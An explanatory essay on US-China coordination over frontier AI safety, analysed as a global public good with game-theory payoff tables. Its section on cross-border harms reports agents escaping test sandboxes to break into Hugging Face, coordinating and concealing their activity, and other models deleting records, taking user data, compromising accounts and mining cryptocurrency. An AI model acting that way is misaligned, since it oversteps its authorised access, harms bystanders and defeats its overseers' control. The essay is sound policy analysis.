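# Frontier AI safety as a global public good: coordination between the United States and China

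## Frontier AI, the two states and the measures at issue

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and suggest an experiment, whereas older AI programs did one job each, such as recognising faces or playing chess. Many such general-purpose systems now also work as agents, carrying out a long series of steps on a computer by themselves after a person sets a goal.

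Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, and both governments regard it as a source of economic and military strength. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, and Chinese firms are developing their own. Yet both countries face some of the same dangers, such as AI agents that break into hospital computers. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

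The two governments use different words for the technology. Under an order that Trump signed that month, the executive branch is to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The reason given in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) is that the new term better conveys "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but the order's definition for now covers the same technologies as the existing federal definition of AI, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out.

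### Which systems count, and who builds them

Which models are "most capable at a given time" keeps changing, so a law or an agreement needs a more stable definition. Lawmakers have mostly used compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) needed to train a model. A common reference point is 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform that many, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need less than two weeks. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that roughly this figure appears in South Korean law and in a framework from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would use a comparable threshold.

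Compute is a practical threshold because a developer knows it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities are unknown until someone tests it. But training methods improve, so a later model can match an earlier one with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. The GCSP article describes a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, to combine a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations with demonstrated capabilities well beyond the earlier state of the art, and to review the range as algorithms change.

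The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, also builds models and publishes much of the country's research on their risks.

These companies release their models in different ways. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter it. After publishing the weights, the developer cannot in practice recall the copies or see what people do with them.

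Chinese developers have leaned towards open weights, and Zhipu's board secretary, Xiao Lei, expects the Chinese market to keep to open models as a way of winning influence, according to *【ＡＩ】智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong financial news service etnet. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that he also favours more open models, because he fears that a few large laboratories will otherwise shape regulation to suit themselves. At the same hearing, which Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* covered, he accused Chinese developers of distilling American models (training their own systems on those models' outputs) and called "distilling" a polite word for stealing.

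### The risks and the safety protocols

Four dangers recur in the policy documents that the GCSP article surveys: attacks on computer networks and infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation of people, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably control. The article acknowledges that the science on loss of control is uncertain. It is also somewhat optimistic, because it counts frameworks and draft laws as signs of agreement whether or not anyone enforces them.

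A safety protocol is a stated practice that lowers the risk from a frontier system. Six kinds are candidates for coordination, and they apply at different points in a model's life cycle.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test models before release for abilities such as exploiting flaws in a power grid's software or guiding a beginner through growing a virus. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order rejects licensing outright. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, has a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release, GCSP reports. That framework is the laboratory's own document, not a statute.

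While the tests run, the model has to be contained so that it can't reach anything outside them. Testers usually use a sandbox, a set of machines with no route to the open internet. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, which cited Reuters.

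Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. Ordinary security measures can protect the weights. A developer can limit how many employees have access to them and cap the rate at which data leaves its servers, so that nobody can quickly copy out a file of many hundreds of gigabytes unnoticed. These measures no longer protect an open-weight model once its weights are published.

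Safeguards against misuse are meant to keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities, for example by blocking requests for help with a nerve agent. Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, a remark that GCSP takes as a sign of convergence. Open weights also complicate that aim, since a person who runs a model on private machines can leave out the filter and retrain the model to stop refusing.

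California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights, and New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours to report. Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting, according to GCSP. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the United States and China to share such reports, each government would first have to require its own large companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. Triolo thinks an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably be reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold if it crossed the border, but it might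 not meet Chan's.

The most demanding protocol is a threshold at which development stops. A developer or a state says in advance which ability would make it halt training or withhold a model until better safeguards exist. One such ability would be copying itself to outside servers and continuing to run there. This protocol creates the most direct conflict between competition and safety. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected recent calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a secondhand account on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. One of them, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory, nevertheless wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Even people who oppose a general slowdown might therefore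 accept a narrow threshold.

### Three degrees of coordination

Two states can coordinate on any of these protocols at very different depths, and much confusion about what is possible comes from failing to distinguish between those depths.

The least demanding measure is for the two states to exchange information. Each tells the other how it tests models, or that an accident has happened, and neither has to change anything at home. The incident channel is one example. Bessent described another on 10 November 2026, when he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

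A deeper form of coordination is for each state to adopt the same standard independently. Neither promises the other anything, and either can drop the standard at any time. The similar compute thresholds in Chinese and American documents are a partial example, although nobody negotiated them. Talks can encourage this kind of convergence. In a 2026 Caixin column, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks address what developers must do before they release a system.

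The most far-reaching measure is a binding agreement with verification, in which each state accepts an obligation to the other and has some way to check compliance without relying on the other's word. Arms control treaties are the familiar model. Chan called such a treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

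Deception does more harm the deeper the coordination goes. A false accident report deprives a government of some knowledge, but a government that halts a training run while its rival secretly continues may lose its lead. Verification therefore matters much more for agreements on thresholds than for talks about testing methods.

Some commitments fall between these degrees. Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The agreement is more than an exchange of views, since each leader apparently accepted a limit, but it falls far short of a treaty because it has no text or means of verification.

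### The people and bodies involved

In the United States, the White House sets the direction. In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton that answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days, ending in February 2027, to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, and its remit includes how companies report breaches. The Treasury handles relations with China on AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent has described himself as "the person who manages the relationship with China on AI", and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* likewise identifies him as the lead American official on relations with Beijing.

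Technical knowledge is held by a separate body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its work would stay more or less the same under the new name. CAISI evaluates models, often through voluntary agreements with developers, and is the industry's main point of contact in government.

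Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, led a first AI dialogue in September 2026, and their governments set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's UDN. China's Commerce Ministry says the dialogue is part of the mechanism for trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Foreign Ministry gives China's public position on international AI governance. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun welcomed exchanges with Washington but said that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The chief domestic regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which oversees the internet and registers generative AI services before companies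 offer them to the public.

China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, called its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described it as a platform for speaking to foreigners that was not yet set up to do significant research or testing of its own. Its tasks may be widening. Tsinghua AIIG, an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, says the association will continue research on frontier safety evaluation and promote standards. Still, if the incident channel needs technical staff at both ends, as Triolo suggests, it is not obvious who would provide them in Beijing.

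Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as those between Bessent and He. Track 2 talks are between private experts, who cannot commit their countries to anything. This lets them float ideas, but it also means their conclusions are not binding. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts. Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI specialists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023.

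The many open channels have produced little. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can produce, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump's public statements are also mixed. He has called warnings about AI a hoax, and in Shenzhen in November he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it but also said "we have to be careful".

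The United States and China both profess some fear of these risks, yet they have agreed to little. One explanation comes from economics. A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can be excluded, so each beneficiary is tempted to let others pay for it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked whether this description helps with advanced AI, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons. If it fits, the difficulty between the two states is at least partly over who bears the burden of safety. If they are held back mainly by fear of falling behind, calling safety a public good may do little to bring an agreement closer.

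## Whether AI safety is a public good

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival and non-excludable, whether or not a government provides it. Paul Samuelson, who brought the theory into modern economics in 1954, described non-rival goods as those for which each person's consumption leads to "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a symphony, which two people can both enjoy, with a grain of rice, which only one of them can eat. A good is non-excludable if people can't be prevented from benefiting from it. For example, someone who pays for a streetlight can't stop the neighbours from seeing by it.

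Textbooks usually credit Samuelson with both tests for a public good, non-rivalry and non-excludability. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* shows that the economist Richard Musgrave first combined them into one definition, in 1969. The history matters a little here because a good can meet one test without meeting the other. Many things that make AI safer are non-rival, as Samuelson required, but their owners can easily stop others from using them.

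The two tests sort goods into four kinds. Food is a private good, both rival and excludable. A film in a cinema is a club good, because many people can watch it at once but the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool good, since nobody can easily keep boats out and every fish that one crew catches is lost to the rest. A public good is neither rival nor excludable, and the standard example is national defence. All residents get the level of defence that their country produces, including those who wanted more and those who wanted none.

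An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it. Every public good has such effects, but many externalities are not public goods. For example, if an AI company pays to train security engineers and some of them leave for a competitor, the competitor benefits without having paid. That benefit is rival, because each engineer can work for only one employer at a time.

In 1999 Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern counted a public good as global if its benefits cross borders, generations and population groups, according to *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* (Ress 2013), a collection of definitions by economists and international bodies. They argued that such goods are in short supply because the side effects of what people do are increasingly international, while nation states still make most policy. There is no world government that can tax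 the United States and China to pay for safer AI, the way a city taxes its residents to pay for streetlights.

Other definitions in the collection are less strict. The OECD counts a good as global if it benefits people all over the world, even to different extents. The economist Todd Sandler calls a good "impurely public" if it is partly rival or partly excludable. These looser definitions are useful because very little to do with AI is completely non-rival and non-excludable.

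### Five things called AI safety

Whether AI safety is a public good depends on what people mean by the phrase. They use it for research papers, secret test questions, locked-down servers and chatbots that give correct answers.

| What people call "AI safety" | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone shut others out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published alignment method | No | No, once it is public | Public |
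| An evaluation dataset that must stay secret | No, among trusted testers | Yes | Club |
| The protection that a well-contained model gives outsiders | No | No | Public |
| Knowledge of an incident | No | Yes, until someone publishes it | Club at first, public afterwards |
| A reliable commercial product | Yes, each query takes up computing time | Yes | Private |

Alignment means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Once a laboratory publishes a method for this, teams in Hangzhou and San Francisco can use it at the same time, and neither can exclude the other. A patent might restrict commercial use, and both teams still need chips and skilled staff to apply the method. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish the computing power, money and talent that go into safety research in general, which are rival and excludable, from the knowledge it produces, which often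 is not.

The secret dataset is different because it is useful only while most people can't see it. Suppose it holds several hundred questions that test whether a model can help someone grow a virus. If the questions leak onto the internet, later models may be trained on them, and testers will then learn little from those models' scores. Some of the questions might also help a person with bad intentions. A few trusted testers can share the dataset without using it up, which makes it a club good, although each new member raises the chance of a leak.

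A developer owns its model and can sell or refuse access to it, but containing the model also protects people outside the developer's control. A hospital is protected from attack by an escaped agent even if it has never heard of the developer, and protecting one hospital doesn't reduce the protection of others.

A reliable product is the simplest case to classify, since customers pay for it and the seller can exclude those who don't. A developer can also exclude others from knowledge of an incident by keeping it private, but that knowledge becomes a public good once someone publishes it. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September would make such knowledge a club good with two members, while a public register of incidents would make it available to everyone.

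There is no single answer to whether AI safety as a whole is a public good. The best candidate for a global public good is a lower risk that frontier systems seriously harm people who have no say in how developers build them. The World Health Organization, in a definition that Ress quotes, separates final public goods, such as the eradication of polio, from intermediate ones that help to bring them about, such as international health regulations. Lower risk from frontier AI is a final good in this sense, and methods, datasets and incident reports are means to it. The means need not be public goods themselves. For example, a vaccine maker can charge for every dose, and everybody still benefits when the disease disappears.

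### The argument for coordination

The case for coordination between states rests on four premises:

1. Some harms from frontier AI cross borders, and nobody can opt out of them.
2. Lowering the risk of those harms benefits everyone, and one country's benefit leaves no less for others.
3. States that act alone supply too little of this risk reduction.
4. Coordination can add to the supply at an acceptable cost.

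If all four premises hold, the United States and China each have a selfish reason to coordinate on safety while they compete on everything else. The global nature of the risks is not enough to make AI safety a public good. A worldwide wheat shortage is also a global risk, but wheat is a private good, so the argument needs the second and third premises too. Advocates sometimes argue from global risk alone. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 inferred from the "global nature of these risks" that the world must recognise AI safety as a global public good.

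### Harms that cross borders

Many AI failures affect only the country where they happen. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, lists faulty self-driving cars, biased algorithms and deepfakes in domestic politics as problems that each country can handle through its own laws. He argues that models that make it easy to design a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack endanger people everywhere. Castro is a vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. He does not want shared rules or harmonised laws, so his support for the first premise doesn't come from a general wish for more regulation.

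Until 2026 the evidence for this premise came mostly from laboratory tests and forecasts. Then AI agents under test or in training began to reach other people's systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and were inside its production systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, six days later, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Hugging Face had no part in the test and no chance to decline the risk.

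Between July and September Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own, all from security evaluations in which it had mistakenly connected models to the internet. One model read a user's personal information on a third party's system. Another mistook a real business with a similar name for its fictional target, then downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model compromised accounts unrelated to its task before backing off, and a fourth model uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. Chinese developers have had related trouble. In December 2025 researchers working with ROME, an agent model from Alibaba, noticed it trying to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

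The case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is an unclear example of harm crossing a national border, because both companies are American but people all over the world keep models and data on Hugging Face. The agents that reached an Australian government portal in 2026 are a clearer example, since none of the main frontier developers is Australian. There is also no obvious reason why the other intrusions would have stopped at a border, since an agent that can break into a company in New York can probably break into one in Shanghai. The damage in these cases was modest compared with the harms that worry governments, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals, so the cases support the claim that such harms can spread but are much weaker evidence of how large they might be.

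The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Because it counts reported incidents, some of the rise may reflect the attention that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the alarming interpretation of these events. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he thinks the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them, the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and the incidents were "totally preventable". Treasury Secretary Bessent has similarly said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagrees with LeCun. He told a conference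 in November that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure to the agents, and that the same could easily happen in financial markets.

LeCun's explanation fits Anthropic's cases well, since nobody meant those models to have an internet connection. It seems less complete for Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the evaluators expected each agent to work alone, but the agents found ways to communicate, divided the labour and in some cases tried to conceal what they were doing. Some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, which may have pushed them to look elsewhere. Better containment might have stopped all of this, but weak containment doesn't explain why the agents tried.

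The first premise does not depend on who is right about this. If a nuclear reactor leaks because of bad welding, the fallout still drifts over the neighbouring country. LeCun's point challenges the third premise. If containment is cheap and well understood, a competent company may do enough of it without diplomacy. He thinks many laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and ignorance is probably part of the explanation. But OpenAI also bore only some of the cost of its leak, and economists would expect such a company to spend too little on preventing one.

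### Who gains from lower risk

The second premise is easiest to accept for accidents. If an American developer keeps its agents contained, companies in Shenzhen and Nairobi are both safer, and protecting one does not reduce the protection of the other. Castro argues that neither the United States nor China gains when the other mishandles a dangerous model. The premise is harder to accept for deliberate attacks, because a government that plans to use frontier models against foreign networks may regard some restrictions on them as a loss. The OECD's definition would exclude a good that makes any consumer worse off, so fewer accidents would qualify, but a limit on a state's own cyber operations might not.

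Critics can also object that safety research is dual-use. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers made them better at following instructions and less likely to produce harmful text, but also far more useful to businesses and armies. If the United States published a better technique of this kind, Chinese developers could use it to make stronger models. Washington would have to weigh the benefit of safer Chinese models against the disadvantage of more capable ones. The technique is still non-rival, because Chinese use would not prevent American laboratories from using it, but it would reduce the American lead, which the two governments are competing over.

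Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox" and respond by distinguishing kinds of safety work. They think developers can clearly separate some of it from progress in capabilities: tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and access controls. Alignment research and reliability improvements are much harder to separate. They also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe an advance in capabilities as safety work.

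This answer keeps the premise but narrows it. Everyone gains when the risk of an accident falls, but not necessarily from the release of every method that lowers it. The published alignment method passes both tests more clearly than almost anything else in the table, yet it may be among the things a leading state is least willing to share. A plan for responding to incidents is less impressive as science but much easier to share.

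### Whether states acting alone supply too little

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the third premise with a numerical example. A public good costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two people, so its total value of 200 exceeds its cost. If they split the cost, each gains 100 − 75 = 25. If only one pays, the payer ends up with 100 − 150 = −50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get zero.

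If the other person pays, each person gets 100 by keeping their money and 25 by contributing. If the other does not pay, they get zero by keeping their money and −50 by contributing. Keeping the money is better in both cases, so neither pays and they lose a good that both wanted. In general, two parties should produce a public good when its total value to them exceeds its cost, *v*₁ + *v*₂ > *c*. A self-interested party will pay for the whole good only when its value to that party exceeds the cost, *v*₁ > *c*. Free-riding causes harm when the first condition holds and the second does not.

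This argument applies less well to two great powers than to the many taxpayers for whom economists developed it. As Desmarais-Tremblay recounts, Musgrave's 1939 version relied on a large group, in which one contributor can pay less without noticeably changing the total, and so without reprisals. If the United States abandoned a safety practice, China might well notice and abandon its own, and fear of that response could keep both of them contributing. This weakness would be greater if safety efforts were easy to observe, but a foreign government can't readily tell how carefully a private laboratory contains its models.

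A second objection is that customers will pay more for safety. Companies want a model that doesn't leak their files or delete their records, so developers have a commercial reason to invest in safety before any government asks them to. This is true of the reliable product in the table, and some of the investment helps other people, because the access controls that protect customers may also protect strangers. But customers are paying for their own safety, not for that of bystanders. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI in the July test, and the business whose records Anthropic's model deleted was not the intended target of anything. Blomquist and colleagues observe that a company bears the full cost of a safety measure and can't capture all of its benefits. The market is therefore likely to supply plenty of reliability and too little protection for bystanders. A scandal that frightens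 customers away narrows this gap, but usually after the harm has occurred.

The objection to calling AI safety a public good that I find hardest to dismiss depends on the size of the parties, so it would not arise for a textbook example like streetlights.

A state with a lot to lose may pay for a public good by itself. Suppose the good in the example is worth 200 to the leading state and still 100 to its rival. If the leader pays the full cost of 150, it gains 50, whereas it gains nothing if no one pays. It therefore pays, and the rival benefits for free. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". The United States has more frontier developers than any other country and many computer networks to protect, so it might fund enough safety work out of self-interest, whether or not China contributes.

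This probably explains why governments do any safety work at all, but it doesn't show that they do enough. A leading state buys safety only until the next precaution would cost more than it is worth to that state, and ignores what the precaution would be worth to everyone else. Suppose a further precaution costs 80 and is worth 60 to the leader and 40 to the rival. The two states should take it because it is worth 100 to them together, but the leader won't take it alone. The leader also can't buy every kind of safety. The United States can't pay to contain a model on a Chinese server, and where safety is a weakest-link good, the least careful developer sets the level for all. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately may speed up the race between them and so lose some of the safety they have paid for.

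The third premise therefore holds best for precautions that mainly protect outsiders. On the fourth, Castro points out that joint work on testing and incident analysis would spare each country from repeating the other's experiments, and that American and Soviet scientists cooperated on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material during the Cold War. Whether the drawbacks of cooperating are acceptable depends mostly on what each side would reveal to its rival, which varies by measure.

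### The economists' sense and the diplomats' sense

Diplomats use "global public good" more loosely, often for anything valuable that a country or institution makes available to the world. The Chinese term is 全球公共产品, literally "global public product". Chinese economists use 公共产品 for the textbook concept, and the Chinese government also applies the longer term to initiatives it offers other countries. Chinese officials have described the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of loans and construction projects abroad, in similar terms. A railway is not a public good in the economists' sense, because its operator can turn away people without tickets and a full train has no room for another passenger.

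The looser usage also appears outside China. In 2002 the American political scientist Joseph Nye proposed a US strategy based on global public goods, and his list of these goods, which Ress reproduces, included maintaining regional balances of power. Beijing would be unlikely to see an American-led balance of power in Asia as a benefit to everyone. Francisco Sagasti and Keith Bezanson had already complained in 2001 of "indiscriminate claims" in the name of global public goods, and they wanted to distinguish clearly between these goods and international outcomes that are merely desirable.

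Some economists have tried to bring the two senses closer together. The chapter *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* counts a good as "de facto public" if it is open to all, even if people could have been excluded from it. Whether a good is public therefore depends partly on technology and policy. An open-weight model fits this description, but publishing the weights can reduce safety because users can then remove the safeguards. A government that offers the world an open model as a public good in the diplomatic sense could thus reduce the supply of safety, which is a public good in the economic sense.

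The two senses also imply different relations between the parties. An initiative has a donor, who gets the credit and usually sets the terms. Other countries can decline an initiative, but they can't decline a public good in the economists' sense, for which the usual difficulty is finding enough contributors. When a Chinese official calls AI safety a 全球公共产品, he may mean that both powers should pay for it, or that China is offering training and technology to poorer countries. An American who knows only the second meaning may mistake an invitation to share costs for an attempt to gain influence.

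### What Blomquist and colleagues conclude

In March 2025, Blomquist and fifteen colleagues at institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published the most thorough treatment of the question so far. They do not all agree with every point in it, and the views are their own, since Carnegie takes no institutional position on public policy.

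Blomquist and colleagues compared four international documents from 2024 and found that each describes a different public good. The Venice scientists emphasised safety protocols and verification. A declaration signed in New York by 21 researchers and policy specialists emphasised scientific knowledge. A Chinese report released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai treated the capacity to govern AI as the public good, and a United Nations advisory body included institutions and infrastructure as well. Blomquist and colleagues do not choose between these accounts. They conclude that AI safety has several layers, some of which are non-rival and non-excludable, and that the tools for producing safety can be rival or excludable even when the safety itself is neither.

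Their main worry is accountability. Most people now expect the leading developers and the states that host them to make frontier AI safe. If safety becomes the responsibility of all humanity, those few may find it easier to do less. Companies might also invest less in safety research if they expect to have to give away the results. And poorer countries could end up bound by rules that slow their development to reduce risks that richer countries created. Climate negotiators faced a similar complaint and answered it with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but not the same ones.

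The worry about accountability is reasonable as a prediction of how politicians and companies will talk, but it does not follow from the theory, which concerns who benefits from a good and leaves open who should pay for it. Clean air is a public good, and a government can still make a polluting factory pay for filters. Similarly, Bessent can hold OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in without denying that everyone gains from better containment. Blomquist and colleagues themselves suggest starting with national and regional rules, which keep it clear who must do what. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident led first to domestic reforms in the United States and only later contributed to international standards.

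Most of the paper is cautious about policy and offers a research agenda instead of recommendations. But its closing pages call for treating AI safety as a "fundamental public good requiring coordinated global action", which is more than its analysis establishes. The paper also leaves open whether calling something a public good has ever led governments to contribute more to it. Frontier AI safety depends mostly on a few contributors, and a serious lapse by one could undo much of the others' work.

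## How unequal safety efforts add up

How much one careless contributor can undo depends on how the contributors' efforts combine. In the simplest theory of public goods, efforts add up, so a dollar adds the same amount whoever gives it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount any member supplies, or min(*x*₁, *x*₂) for two contributors. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount, or max(*x*₁, *x*₂).

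*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Varian, illustrates the three rules with the defences of a city. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If the enemy can climb over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the builder who makes the least effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

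Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applied this thinking to states, with climate change, disease eradication and asteroid defence among his examples. On climate change, countries' efforts add together, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions. Eradication is a weakest-link good, because a disease can spread again from any country where it survives. The last endemic case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* points out that the disease would still exist if health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. An asteroid needs only one successful deflection, and a single country would gain enough to pay for it alone. A review of *Why Cooperate?* casts some doubt on that last case, since leaders would rather leave the cost to another country that could also afford it.

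### The same effort in three games

Suppose the United States and China can each make one safety effort, which subtracts 4 from the payoff of the state that makes it. In each table below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

If efforts add, and each gives both states 3, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

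| | China makes the effort | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US makes the effort** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **US does not** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each state's payoff is 1 higher if it free-rides, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that neither acts, though both would prefer that both act (the top left cell).

If the benefit appears only when both make the effort, and is then worth 6 to each, they are in a stag hunt:

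| | China makes the effort | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US makes the effort** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **US does not** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both states act and one in which neither does. Neither state gains by holding back if the other acts, so the obstacle is doubt about whether the other will act. If *p* is the chance that it will, making the effort is worth 6*p* − 4, which is positive only when *p* exceeds two-thirds, so a government that puts the chance at just over half will still do nothing.

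If one effort is enough to give each state 6, both have a reason to wait:

| | China makes the effort | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **US makes the effort** | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| **US does not** | 6, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria in which exactly one state acts, and each state prefers the one in which the other acts. In a third equilibrium, each state independently acts with probability one-third, so the chance that neither acts is (2/3)² = 4/9, or about 44%.

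Joint effort leaves each state with 2 in all three tables, so the games differ only in what a lone effort achieves. Suppose a lone effort is worth *b* to each state and a joint effort is worth 6. The game is a stag hunt if *b* is below 2, a prisoner's dilemma if it is between 2 and 4, and a waiting game if it is above 4. A measure can therefore create a stag hunt without being a strict weakest-link good, as long as a lone effort yields less than a third of the full benefit. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, call the in-between cases "weaker link" and "better shot". In their model a weaker-link good has only one equilibrium, so the danger that both states get stuck doing nothing may arise partly because the choice in this example is all-or-nothing.

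The order of moves matters too. In the stag hunt, if the United States acts first and China sees this, China follows because doing so gives it 2 rather than 0. Varian shows the same effect when contributors can choose how much effort to make. If one moves first, the best of the many weakest-link equilibria becomes the only one. In the waiting game, moving first helps a state that wants to avoid the effort, because it can visibly do nothing and leave the work to its rival. Moving first doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma that the states play once.

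Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. He thought this helped to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everybody doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the idea in the laboratory and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best-shot. But their subjects moved one after another, which makes weakest-link cooperation easiest, and the United States and China can't observe each other's AI laboratories as easily as those subjects could observe each other's moves.

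### Which rule fits which safety protocol

| Measure | Closest rule | What decides the total |
|---|---|---|
| Containment during testing | Weakest link | One escape can harm everybody |
| Protection of model weights | Weakest link | A thief can choose the least guarded model |
| Safeguards against misuse | Weakest link | A terrorist can choose the model that refuses least |
| Threshold for stopping development | Weakest link | The dangerous ability still arrives if one developer carries on |
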